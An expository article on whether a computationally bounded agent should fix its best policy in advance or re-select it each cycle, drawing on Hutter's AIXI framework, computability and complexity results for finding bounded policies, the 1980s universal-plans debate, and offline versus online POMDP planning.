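# Should a bounded agent fix its best policy in advance or choose again as it goes?

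## What does it mean to fix a bounded policy in advance, and what is the alternative?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts on an environment and receives information and rewards in return. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every possible history of events so far. Much of the classical theory looks for the best policy and ignores the work of computing it. A bounded agent's program is limited in length and in how long it can run before each action, so the agent cannot carry out most policies. The designer, or some part of the agent, has to choose from those that remain.

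That pick can happen once, before the agent starts, and stand for the agent's whole life, or it can happen again each time the agent is about to act, based on what the agent has learned by then. The two procedures do equally well for an unbounded agent under fairly mild conditions, but for a bounded agent one can do better than the other, as a toy case with only two policies shows.

### Cycles, histories and values

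Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who began this work at the Swiss institute IDSIA, gave the subject its usual formal setting. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it, agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $y_k$. The environment answers with a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history before cycle $k$ is the full record of what has passed between them:

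$$h_{<k} = y_1x_1\,y_2x_2\dots y_{k-1}x_{k-1}$$

A policy $p$ is a function from histories to actions, $y_k = p(h_{<k})$, where the history before the first cycle is empty and written $\epsilon$. Because its actions depend on the history, a policy can react to events. For example, "play $a$ until it first gives no reward, then play $b$" is a single policy, and an agent following it does not change its policy when it switches to $b$. Fixing a policy in advance is therefore a much weaker commitment than fixing a list of actions.

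The agent runs for a finite number $m$ of cycles and tries to maximize its total reward. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win and no reward between wins. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play terribly, because almost no move earns one.

Suppose first that the environment is a known deterministic program $q$. The value of policy $p$ after history $h_{<k}$ is then simply the sum of rewards $r_k+\dots+r_m$ that the agent will receive if it follows $p$ from cycle $k$ on. Call this sum $V^p_q(h_{<k})$. An agent that does not know its environment gives each candidate $q$ a weight $w(q)$ and averages:

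$$V^p(h_{<k}) = \frac{\sum_{q} w(q)\,V^p_q(h_{<k})}{\sum_{q} w(q)}$$

Both sums run only over the environments that fit the history, meaning those that would have produced exactly these percepts in response to these actions. All learning in the theory happens as new percepts rule out environments and the denominator scales up the weights of those that remain.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

The formula leaves the weights open. Hutter takes them from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. Every environment that a program can compute gets a place on the list, with the weight

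$$\xi(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's weighs 1,024 times as much. The programs are self-delimiting (none of them is the beginning of another), which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. The resulting weighted average is the universal mixture, $\xi$ for short, and the definition has lasted: *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states it in the same form. It does depend somewhat on the computer for which the programs are written, a dependence that Hutter regards as slight.

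Hutter's main argument for trusting these weights is that, if the true environment is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ converge quickly to the true probabilities along the history that actually unfolds. He adds that good predictions do not by themselves guarantee good behaviour. As defined, value under $\xi$ is only a principled guess about future reward.

AIXI is the agent that maximises value under the universal mixture with no limit on computation. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

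$$y_k = \arg\max_{y}\;\max_{p\,:\,p(h_{<k})=y}\;\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^p_q(h_{<k})$$

with the sum again over environments that fit the history. The operator $\arg\max$ returns the item for which a quantity is greatest. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Take any policy and add up its future reward in every surviving environment, with short environments counting for more. Among the policies that would begin with action $y$, find the one with the highest total. Then perform the action whose best policy comes out on top. (The denominator has gone because it is the same for every policy and cannot affect the ranking.) No computer can carry this out exactly, so AIXI serves as a standard against which to hold real agents.

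### The policies within reach

To get from AIXI to something a machine could run, Hutter limits the agent's program to $l$ bits and $t$ computation steps per cycle. The policy class $\Pi_{l,t}$ contains the policies that such programs compute. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ binary strings of length $l$ or less, so the class is finite, and after any history at least one of its members has the highest value.

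The time limit applies per cycle, and a program may keep intermediate results from one cycle to the next. Hutter doubts that any practically interesting system works without keeping such results. The limits apply only to the policies, so the environments in the mixture can be arbitrarily long and slow. The limits also don't cover the computation needed to find the best policy in the class, which could be far greater than that needed to run it.

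### Two rules for choosing

The two procedures from the beginning now have exact forms. Write $V^p_\xi$ for value under the universal mixture.

$$\textbf{Advance choice:}\quad p^* = \arg\max_{p\in\Pi_{l,t}} V^p_\xi(\epsilon), \qquad y_k = p^*(h_{<k})\ \text{ in every cycle } k$$

$$\textbf{Re-selection:}\quad p^*_k = \arg\max_{p\in\Pi_{l,t}} V^p_\xi(h_{<k}), \qquad y_k = p^*_k(h_{<k})\ \text{ in cycle } k \text{ only}$$

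Both lines use the same policy class and the same mixture. Under advance choice, the agent ranks the policies once, at the empty history. Under re-selection, it ranks them at the history it has reached, follows the top-ranked policy for one action, and then ranks them all again.

Re-selection needs a convention for policies that would not have produced the current history because they would have acted differently in some earlier cycle. Hutter still considers these policies, since "an inconsistent algorithm may become the best one in later cycles". He scores them by leaving the past actions as they were and letting each policy act from the present cycle onward.

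Advance choice is closely related to bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program on the same machine does better in the given environments. If $\Pi_{l,t}$ contains exactly the programs the machine can run, and the given environments are those of the mixture, advance choice picks a boundedly optimal program.

When do the two rules agree? The relevant notion is time-consistency. The policy $p^*$ is time-consistent if it is still a best choice after every history it can lead to:

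$$V^{p^*}_\xi(h_{<k}) \ge V^p_\xi(h_{<k})\quad\text{for all } p\in\Pi_{l,t}\text{ and all } h_{<k}\text{ that } p^*\text{ can lead to}$$

If this holds, an agent that ranked the policies again would have no reason to switch. Hutter shows that it holds when the lifetime $m$ is constant and the class contains every policy. Combining the separate choices made in each cycle then gives the same policy as choosing once at the start.

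Work on time-inconsistency mostly concerns a different cause, the way an agent weighs rewards at different times. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that some common discount functions, which value near rewards above distant ones, lead an agent to abandon its own plans. A sliding horizon has a similar effect. An agent that always plans for the next $h$ cycles has a slightly different goal in cycle 2 than in cycle 1, because it now counts rewards from one later cycle. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids this problem by giving the agent a fixed, finite lifetime. In that paper, a policy is time-consistent if, after every history, its action has the highest value of all actions, assuming the agent will keep following the policy.

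Neither cause is present when the lifetime and the mixture are fixed. The agent's goal stays the same, and its beliefs change only because percepts rule out environments. If the best policy still changes, the cause must be something the limited class leaves out.

### A ten-cycle example

Suppose an agent acts for ten cycles. It is in environment A with probability 0.6 and in environment B with probability 0.4. In A, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and action $b$ earns 0. In B, the rewards are reversed. The policy class contains only "always $a$" and "always $b$", perhaps because the length limit is too tight for any program that reacts to rewards.

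For a choice from a list like this, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the formula $\arg\max_i \sum_j p_jR_{i,j}$, where $p_j$ is the probability of environment $j$ and $R_{i,j}$ is the total reward of policy $i$ in it. At the start, "always $a$" has an expected total reward of $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$, and "always $b$" has $0.6\times0+0.4\times10=4$. An agent that chooses in advance therefore picks "always $a$". If the environment is B, the agent plays $a$ ten times and gets no reward, even though the first zero proves that it is not in A.

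Re-selection begins in the same way, because the history is still empty and the ranking is still 6 to 4. The agent plays $a$ and sees a reward. From then on the numbers look different:

| History so far | Value of "always $a$" | Value of "always $b$" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 6 | 4 |
| Played $a$, received 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Played $a$, received 0 | 0 | 9 |

In A the agent keeps to $a$ and ends with 10. In B it loses the first cycle, goes over to $b$, and ends with 9. The expected total is

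$$0.6\times10 + 0.4\times9 = 9.6$$

An agent that knew its environment from the outset would get 10. Re-selection gets 0.4 less, which is one lost reward times the probability of being in B. Advance choice gets 4 less. The bottom row of the table also shows a failure of time-consistency, because "always $a$" was the best choice at the start but can lead to the history in that row, after which it is the worse of the two policies.

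More generally, suppose A has probability $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ and the agent lives for $m$ cycles. Choosing in advance gives an expected total of $\theta m$, while re-selecting gives $m-(1-\theta)$. The gap is $(1-\theta)(m-1)$, which is zero if there is only one cycle or A is certain, and otherwise grows in proportion to the number of cycles after the first.

The example favours re-selection, though. The agent learns everything there is to know from its first reward, whichever action it tries, and it loses nothing by switching actions or ranking the policies again. The policy class is also very limited. If it had one more member, "play $a$ once, then keep to whichever action the first reward favours", advance choice would pick that policy at the start and reach 9.6 too. So the example proves that the two rules can differ over the same class, but it doesn't show how often they differ in classes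 worth using.

The agent can collect the 9.6 without reconsidering in every cycle. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of agent that act on the most optimistic hypothesis about their environment. A "conservative" agent keeps its hypothesis until a percept contradicts it, while a "liberal" agent reconsiders at every step. A conservative agent that started from hypothesis A would play $a$, drop the hypothesis at the first zero, and do as well as re-selection does here, with one revision at most. An agent that fixes its policy in advance is stricter than a conservative one, because it keeps the policy even after the facts contradict the expectation that led it to choose that policy.

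### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast grew out of attempts to make AIXI computable. Hutter's 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, has a section on time bounds that includes a "best vote algorithm". A paper from the same year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, summarizes the idea as running all programs within the length and time limits in each cycle and taking the output with the highest universal value.

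By 2003 both rules appear in a single text by Hutter. He first defines the best agent for a known probability distribution as the one whose policy maximises total expected reward from the first cycle to the last. This agent chooses in advance from all possible policies. He then defines a separate best policy $p^*_k$ for each cycle, "used only in step $k$", and for a constant lifetime the two definitions give the same agent. When he adds the limits $l$ and $t$, he uses the second definition to build AIXItl, a computable agent. In every cycle AIXItl follows the bounded program with the highest proven claim about its own value, and Hutter explicitly lets the selected program change from one cycle to the next.

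Hutter's later book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* has a chapter on computational aspects. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) also has one, in its part on approximating universal agents.

Neither rule includes a method for finding its $\arg\max$. Can anyone compute the best policy in $\Pi_{l,t}$ before the agent starts, and how much of that work would go into histories that never occur? Does re-selection still do better than a policy fixed in advance once choosing takes time and a new policy has to finish what an old one began? And since re-selection is itself a procedure that some program has to carry out, could a designer fix that program in advance?

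## Can the best bounded policy be computed before the agent starts?

A best policy exists because the class $\Pi_{l,t}$ is finite. For any particular $l$, $t$ and lifetime $m$, there is also a program that prints it. If we list the trivial program "print $p$" for each $p$ in the class, one of these programs prints a best policy almost at once, but the list doesn't show which one.

Leike and Hutter (2015) describe the same oddity for AIXI in *On the Computability of AIXI*. For a fixed lifetime, there are only finitely many distinct policies, so a finite string of bits can encode the best one. That makes it computable, but only in a useless sense. They therefore ask whether the function that takes the lifetime as input and returns a best policy is computable. The corresponding question here is whether one general method can take $l$, $t$ and $m$ and return the best policy in $\Pi_{l,t}$.

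A designer can always find out what a policy in the class would do next by stopping its program after $t$ steps and substituting a default action if it hasn't finished, so running the policies is not the obstacle either. The environments in the universal mixture have no such time limit.

### Values known only from below

The designer can estimate the value of a policy $p$ in stages. In stage $s$ she runs the first $s$ environment programs against $p$ for $s$ steps each and adds up the rewards, each multiplied by its program's weight. If rewards are never negative, the total never falls from one stage to the next, and it approaches the true value. Hutter similarly describes an algorithm for AIXI whose successive outputs converge to the right action, but "we can never be sure whether we have already reached it", and the convergence is far too slow for practical use.

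Every stage therefore gives a lower bound on a policy's value. To rank $p$ above $p'$, the designer also needs an upper bound on the value of $p'$. The obvious one is the total so far plus the most that the unfinished programs could still add, which is at most $m$ times their combined weight if no reward exceeds 1. But some of those programs will never finish, so their weight always stays in the upper bound. She can still rank two policies if their values are far enough apart. For closer pairs, she would have to prove, program by program, that the unfinished programs will never add any reward, and no method does that for all of them.

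A single environment is enough to show the difficulty. Let $M$ be any program that takes no input. The environment $E_M$ pays ½ whenever the agent plays $a$. When the agent plays $b$, $E_M$ runs $M$ and pays 1 if $M$ halts. If $M$ runs forever, no further percept ever arrives and the agent earns nothing more. Over $m$ cycles the two simplest policies have these values:

$$V^{\text{always }a} = \frac m2, \qquad V^{\text{always }b} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } M \text{ halts}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

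A method that picked the better policy for every $M$ would also decide whether each $M$ halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Tightly limiting the policies' length and running time doesn't help, because both policies are already about as short and fast as a policy can be.

This is only an illustration, because it concerns a single environment that the designer knows. Under the universal mixture, $E_M$ is one of infinitely many environments, and environments with more weight could determine the choice between $a$ and $b$ whatever $M$ does, so the mixture case needs a separate proof.

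### Hardness for the full mixture

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever computer the environment programs are written for. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. Somebody could then write an environment that contains a copy of that program. It gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what the copy would do, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. An agent that follows the program's policy there receives only zeros. The mixture's predictions along that history converge to the truth, so the value of the policy (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w$. A policy that departs from it at that point would receive full reward in this environment, so its value is at least $w$. The program's policy is therefore not the best, so it cannot be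 AIXI's.

They also build something very like the halting illustration into the mixture itself. Their environment copies the universal mixture until the agent has observed $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. After that, one action brings a reward of ½ in every cycle. The other brings 1 in every cycle if search number $n$ ever succeeds, and otherwise the environment ends. They then choose a reference computer whose mixture gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ⅛. With these weights, the right action beats the wrong one by at least ⅛, so a policy that stays within 1/9 of the best after every history has to answer every such search question correctly. Even nearly best behaviour is therefore uncomputable for that reference computer. But the computer was chosen for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show whether the same holds for every reference computer.

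Both results are about AIXI, whose policies have no limits on length or time, but they carry over to $\Pi_{l,t}$. If there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, an agent can behave in only finitely many ways over $m$ cycles, and a program can store each of them as a table. Given $m$, one can calculate an $l$ and a $t$ large enough for all the tables. At those limits, a general method for finding the best policy in $\Pi_{l,t}$ would return a policy as good as AIXI's on every history it can reach. The argument from the contrary environment depends only on such histories, so it rules out the general method too.

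Some uncomputable problems are worse than others. A problem is computable if a program prints the right answer and stops. It is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer and, after finitely many revisions, get it right, without ever signalling that the last revision has happened. Above that level an ordinary computer cannot even approach the answer in this way, and one would need a machine that can look up whether programs halt. Leike and Hutter establish the following upper limits on the difficulty:

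| Setting | Exactly best policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| Universal mixture, fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Universal mixture, endless future, original definition | Two levels above | One level above |

The right-hand column is always one level easier because of ties. Better estimates eventually separate two actions that differ in value, but if the values are exactly equal, the estimates converge without ever showing whether a tiny difference remains. An agent that accepts a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ can take either action without settling this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports much the same pattern for agents that seek information instead of reward, which have nearly best policies that are limit computable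 over a finite horizon.

Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ideal that no ordinary program can approximate would be useless as a guide to research. But limit computability helps little when the policy must be chosen once, before the first cycle. The designer has to stop the calculation at some point, and the agent must then spend its whole life following the policy that ranked highest when the calculation stopped.

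### How much information is missing?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of agents, led to a short exchange on this difficulty. Kosoy proposes a measure of how many of the bits in a policy's description contribute to its agency, and asks how high that measure can go for policies that a machine with a given number of internal states can carry out. A reader suggested that a short program could try every machine up to some size, see which performs best, and imitate it. If that worked, "the best machine of this size" would be a complete and very brief description of the policy.

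The reader accepted the reply, which was that nobody can compute how well the machines perform, because the measure uses Solomonoff's universal weights. A program could approximate the result if it had some digits of Chaitin's constant, but those digits would count towards its length.

Chaitin's constant is the combined weight of all programs that halt. Anyone who knew its first $n$ binary digits could run all programs in parallel until the total weight of those that had halted reached that figure. After that, no other program of $n$ bits or fewer would ever halt. So the missing information takes few bits, and a designer who had it could approximate the values well enough for many choices. But she cannot compute it, and Hutter notes that the time needed to approximate the constant grows faster with $n$ than any computable function.

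The reader also objected that a theory might leave it undecidable whether two endless sequences have exactly the same value. The reply was that comparing them within any chosen margin of error is enough, and that anyone who insists on exact comparison for repeating sequences can restrict the utilities to those a finite-state machine can define.

### With a prior that a computer can evaluate

The designer can apply the same remedy to the environments. Suppose she gives up the universal mixture and keeps only environment programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits that answer within $\tilde t$ steps per cycle. Her prior, meaning the weights she starts with, now covers a finite list. She can run every policy against every environment for all $m$ cycles, add up the weighted rewards, and take the highest total. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, this takes at most

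$$2^{l+1}\cdot 2^{\tilde l+1}\cdot m\,(t+\tilde t)$$

steps. If the weights and rewards are fractions, the totals are exact and ties do no harm. (Ties come back if the environment is random and a program can only approximate its probabilities, which is why the first row of the table above still has "limit computable" in it.)

The problem is decidable, but there are far too many pairs of policies and environments to try them all. If policies and environments are each limited to 100 bits, about the size of a thirteen-letter word in a text file, there are up to $2^{202}$ pairs, or roughly $6\times10^{60}$.

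Hutter works out the cost of a related agent, which uses a restricted prior of this kind but puts no limit on policies and searches for the best next action directly. Looking $h$ cycles ahead takes time of the order of

$$|\mathcal Y|^{h}\,|\mathcal X|^{h}\cdot 2^{\tilde l}\cdot\tilde t$$

in every cycle, where $|\mathcal Y|$ and $|\mathcal X|$ are the numbers of possible actions and percepts. Two actions, two percepts, ten cycles and 20-bit environments already make this about a trillion times $\tilde t$. He calls the agent practically useless, and the extra factor $2^{\tilde l}$ is only part of the reason. At chess it would be superior to any player that searches the game tree by brute force in time $\tilde t$, but such players are very poor when $\tilde t$ is reasonable.

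### Can a cleverer search avoid the cost?

Exhaustive search is the crudest method, so the computation it needs is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Better evidence comes from *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP has a finite set of hidden states. Each action moves it from one state to another with known probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. A finite mixture of POMDPs is also a POMDP, because the hidden state can include which environment the agent is in.

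The bounded agents in this literature are finite-state controllers. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) defines a $B$-bit controller as a policy with at most $2^B$ memory states, and measures the loss from this limit as the smallest gap between any such controller and the best unrestricted policy. The limit is on memory instead of program length and running time, so the results don't carry over exactly. They do show how hard it is to find the best policy in a small class when the designer knows the environment completely.

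Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, ask whether any plan within a given size limit can reach a goal in a given environment with a probability above a given threshold. The size limit is no larger than the environment's description. In their running example, building a sand castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one, and each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 0.4375. A plan that checks for the moat and makes up to three attempts to dig it before building once reaches 0.46875, and a plan that can loop until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

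Their answers use the standard classes of complexity theory. Problems in P have algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but the hardest of them, the NP-complete problems, have no known polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE covers problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and EXP covers those it can solve in exponential time. NP<sup>PP</sup> lies between NP and PSPACE and includes problems where even checking a solution requires a hard probability calculation.

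| Plans allowed | States listed one by one | States described compactly by true-or-false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| Limited size, no loops | NP-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |
| Limited size, loops allowed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

These results are for agents that can see the current state. In the left-hand column, the size limit surprisingly makes the search harder. If the plan can be any size, the designer can work out the best action for each state and put the results together. Under a size limit, one step of the plan may have to serve several states, so a change that helps in one state can do damage in another.

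The proof of NP-hardness builds an environment from a logical formula, which is a list of clauses about $n$ variables. The environment first picks a clause at random. The plan then sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and reaches the goal if its settings satisfy that clause. A plan of $n+2$ steps has one step to start, one for each variable and one to end, so it must use the same settings for every clause. It is certain to succeed only if a single set of values satisfies all the clauses. Deciding whether such a set exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

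When the agent cannot see the state, limiting the policy does make the best one easier to find. *My Brain is Full* (2013) notes that finding the best unrestricted policy is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and uncomputable for an infinite one, but only NP-hard if the policy has a fixed amount of memory. This is because a policy with $k$ memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) place the search for a deterministic controller of limited size in NP, since any proposed controller can be evaluated by solving a system of linear equations.

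Their own result concerns a much simpler controller, which has no observations or memory and draws every action from the same probability distribution. If the controller can't randomise, it can only repeat one action, so the designer can try each action in turn. Finding the best distribution when it can randomise is NP-hard. In the proof, each point in a network is both a state and an action. Choosing a point moves the agent there, and the agent is penalised whenever it chooses its current point or a neighbour. The best policy spreads its choices evenly over the largest set of points with no two connected, and finding the size of that set is NP-hard.

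Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that guaranteeing a policy close to the best is no easier than finding the best one. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every POMDP, a memoryless policy whose value falls short of the best memoryless policy's by at most a fixed fraction. They note that the hardness extends to policies with a fixed amount of memory.

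These results describe the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms quickly find near-optimal policies for many problems, and they mention a well-known maze for which one bit of memory is enough. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) reports good experimental results from a search that discards whole groups of controllers at once, and finds that further constraints on the problem or the policy can greatly reduce the difficulty. A designer who chooses in advance also has to search only once and can take as long as she likes. So with a computable prior, choosing a policy in advance is possible, but it takes a lot of computation and comes without guarantees.

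### Re-selection needs the same values

None of this by itself favours choosing again. In the first cycle, re-selection and advance choice compute the same $\arg\max$. In later cycles, re-selection still has to sum over infinitely many environments. Hutter says that the value needed to pick the best program in each cycle is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter built a search question into the mixture that comes up only after a run of ones and a zero, and an agent that re-selects would have to answer it at that point.

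The later rankings are in one respect harder to approximate than Hutter's. They use the probability of the next percept given a history, which is the universal probability of the extended history divided by that of the history so far. A designer can approximate both from below, but the estimate of their quotient can rise or fall as both improve, so the quotient is only limit computable. Hutter's ranking avoids this because it leaves out the divisor.

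An agent that keeps running the approximation while it acts has better estimates in cycle 1,000 than in cycle 1 because it has computed for longer, and it would have this advantage even if it had learned nothing from its percepts. AIXItl ranks programs by proven claims, but a designer could also do that before the agent starts, so this ranking doesn't distinguish choosing again from fixing a policy in advance.

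If the prior is computable, re-selection even seems worse than fixing the policy in advance, because it repeats a hard search up to $m$ times and must finish each one before the agent can act. The later searches can be smaller, however, because they can leave out histories that did not occur. The saving depends on what share of the advance computation goes into those histories.

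## What is wasted when every case is settled beforehand?

If the designer works through every history separately, almost all of the advance computation goes into histories that never occur. The agent lives through only one history, but the designer can't tell beforehand which one, so she has to prepare for them all. This can also waste program length, because instructions for cases that never arise take up bits that the agent could have used for something else.

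### Counting the histories

Suppose the agent acts for 20 cycles and each percept takes one of two forms, say a reward of 0 or 1. Before the first cycle there is one possible history, the empty one. Before the second there are two, before the third there are four, and so on. (Only the percepts vary, because the agent's own earlier actions follow from its policy.) A table with one action for each of these histories has

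$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{19} = 2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

rows. The agent uses 20 of them, one per cycle, and never looks at the other 1,048,555. Strictly speaking, a policy also covers histories in which the agent took actions that the policy would never have chosen. With two possible actions, the full table has about 367 billion rows, but the designer can ignore the extra ones because they don't affect the policy's value at the start.

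It is tempting to conclude that an agent that chooses again as it goes would save nearly all of this work. If it re-selects exactly, it saves nothing. To find the value of one policy at the empty history, the designer has to consider all $2^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 percepts. An agent that re-selects must do the same in its first cycle, because both rules start with the same ranking. In cycle 2 it knows the first percept, which leaves $2^{19}$ sequences, and in cycle 3 it has $2^{18}$ to consider. Over the whole lifetime this comes to

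$$2^{20}+2^{19}+\dots+2 = 2^{21}-2$$

sequences per policy, about twice as many as for advance choice. Half of them fall in cycle 1, before the agent has learned anything.

The numbers are smaller if the prior is a short list of deterministic environments, because each policy can then lead to at most one history per environment. Every later ranking still adds to the total computation.

The first ranking takes so much computation because the value of a policy depends on everything that might happen later. The agent saves work only if it leaves part of that future unexamined at first and later searches only what can follow the history it has reached. If it never looks more than five cycles ahead, it considers 32 sequences per policy in each of the first 16 cycles and 30 in the last four cycles together, for a total of 542 instead of about a million. However, it then needs some estimate of what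 lies beyond those five cycles, and its choices are only as good as that estimate.

### The dispute over universal plans

Researchers in AI planning argued about this in the late 1980s. A classical planner receives a starting state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave the planner only the goal and had it work out a reaction for every situation it anticipated. He called the result a universal plan. A robot with such a plan can respond at once when somebody interferes with its work. The plan is a policy that the designer has fixed in advance, but it depends on the robot's current situation instead of the full history.

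Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that these plans would be far too large. He left aside the cost of working a plan out and asked only how much room it would take up. Suppose the robot has $n$ yes-or-no sensors and $a$ actuators that it can switch on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are $2^n$ situations with $2^a$ possible responses to each, so the number of different plans is

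$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

Now suppose the designer builds the plan as a circuit of $g$ logic gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate. Each of the $2g+a$ connections (two into every gate and one into every actuator) can start from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

Every plan can have its own circuit only if there are at least as many possible circuits as plans. Allowing for that many circuits takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and one actuator, and about 15 billion with 40 sensors. Ginsberg adds that a coarser choice of actions wouldn't help much, since the single actuator in this calculation already decides only whether to act.

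His best-known example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways, and a universal plan needs an action for each. He also mentions a chess player who attacks the opponent's queen and assumes the opponent will move it. A universal plan would have to cover every reply, including absurd ones.

Ginsberg noticed that his argument might rule out planning too, because a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates and the same count seems to apply to it. He replied that people do manage to work out what to do, and that programs might do it in a similar way as long as the world behaves predictably.

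Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, used that predictability to argue against him. The count applies to arbitrary functions from situations to actions, and the same reasoning would imply that no machine could interpret a picture, because a picture has too many possible combinations of pixels. But useful tasks have structure, which a designer can exploit to treat a huge number of situations alike.

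To make the point, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks. It finds the bottom block of the model and looks for another block with the same letter. It moves whatever lies on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and goes on to the next letter. It keeps track of its place with a few movable markers. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about $10^{56}$) possible arrangements, and he says it acts correctly in all of them. Its decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

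The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which moves the markers and reports what is under them. In Chapman's program the visual system also reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of finding them in an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. Chapman replies that, apart from reading letters, his visual operations are general-purpose, and that colours could replace the letters. I find this convincing for block stacking, where the robot never needs to know what the junk on top of a block is, but less so for chess, where moving one piece by a square can change the best move.

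*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described the disagreement as being about how much memory an agent should use to save time. A universal plan stores reactions to whole classes of situations, so the agent spends less time on average choosing a response but needs more memory. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. He thought Chapman would accept this distinction.

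None of this settled how small a complete plan can be. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later made the question precise. They call a universal plan complete if it reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable, and they show that it is easy to have a complete plan that is either fast or small:

- A fast plan can store the right action for every state in an enormous decision tree. Finding an action takes only as many steps as there are facts about the state.
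- A small plan can consist of a planner that finds a shortest route from the current state to the goal, takes the first step, and then plans again. It needs little memory but may take very long over each step. (The route has to be a shortest one, because a planner that allowed detours could switch the same fact on and off forever.)

Some planning problems almost certainly have no universal plan that is both small and fast, meaning polynomial in size and running time. For each number of variables $n$, Jonsson and Backstrom construct one planning domain that covers all logical formulas of a standard type. Only the starting state depends on the formula, and the goal can be reached exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If these domains all had small and fast universal plans, a computer could use the plan for $n$ to decide quickly whether any such formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable.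 This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, which most complexity theorists believe does not collapse.

The proof allows the designer unlimited time to prepare. Even given the results of an uncomputable calculation, she could not compress them into a small and fast plan for all such domains. So for some tasks, an agent without room for a huge table has to do much of its computing when it acts. Blockhead is not a counterexample, because copying a stack is easy if it doesn't have to be done in the fewest moves.

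### Planning before the start or during the run

The arguments so far concern the worst case. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, measured the difference between offline and online planning on problems where the agent sees only part of the state. An offline algorithm works out a policy for all situations before the agent starts, while an online algorithm searches ahead from the agent's current belief before each action. The belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the hidden states given its history.

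In one of their tests, called RockSample, a robot moves on a grid of 7 by 7 squares with eight rocks, each of which is good or bad. It earns rewards for sampling good rocks and for leaving the grid on the right-hand side. It can check rocks from a distance, but its sensor becomes less reliable the farther away they are. The problem has 12,545 states. Ross and colleagues prepared two policies offline and recorded how each did alone and in combination with an online search of at most one second per action:

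| Policy prepared offline | Preparation time | Return on its own | Return with online search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeat one action | 4 s | 7.35 | 20.75 |
| Policy computed from 64 sample beliefs | 2,418 s | 5.93 | 21.37 |

The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The first policy drives the robot east until it leaves the grid. The second policy took forty minutes to prepare and earned a lower return. Adding online search roughly tripled the return of each policy or did better, and the choice of offline policy then hardly mattered. Starting from the first policy, the search took 0.86 seconds per action on average, so a run of 100 actions would take less than a minute and a half.

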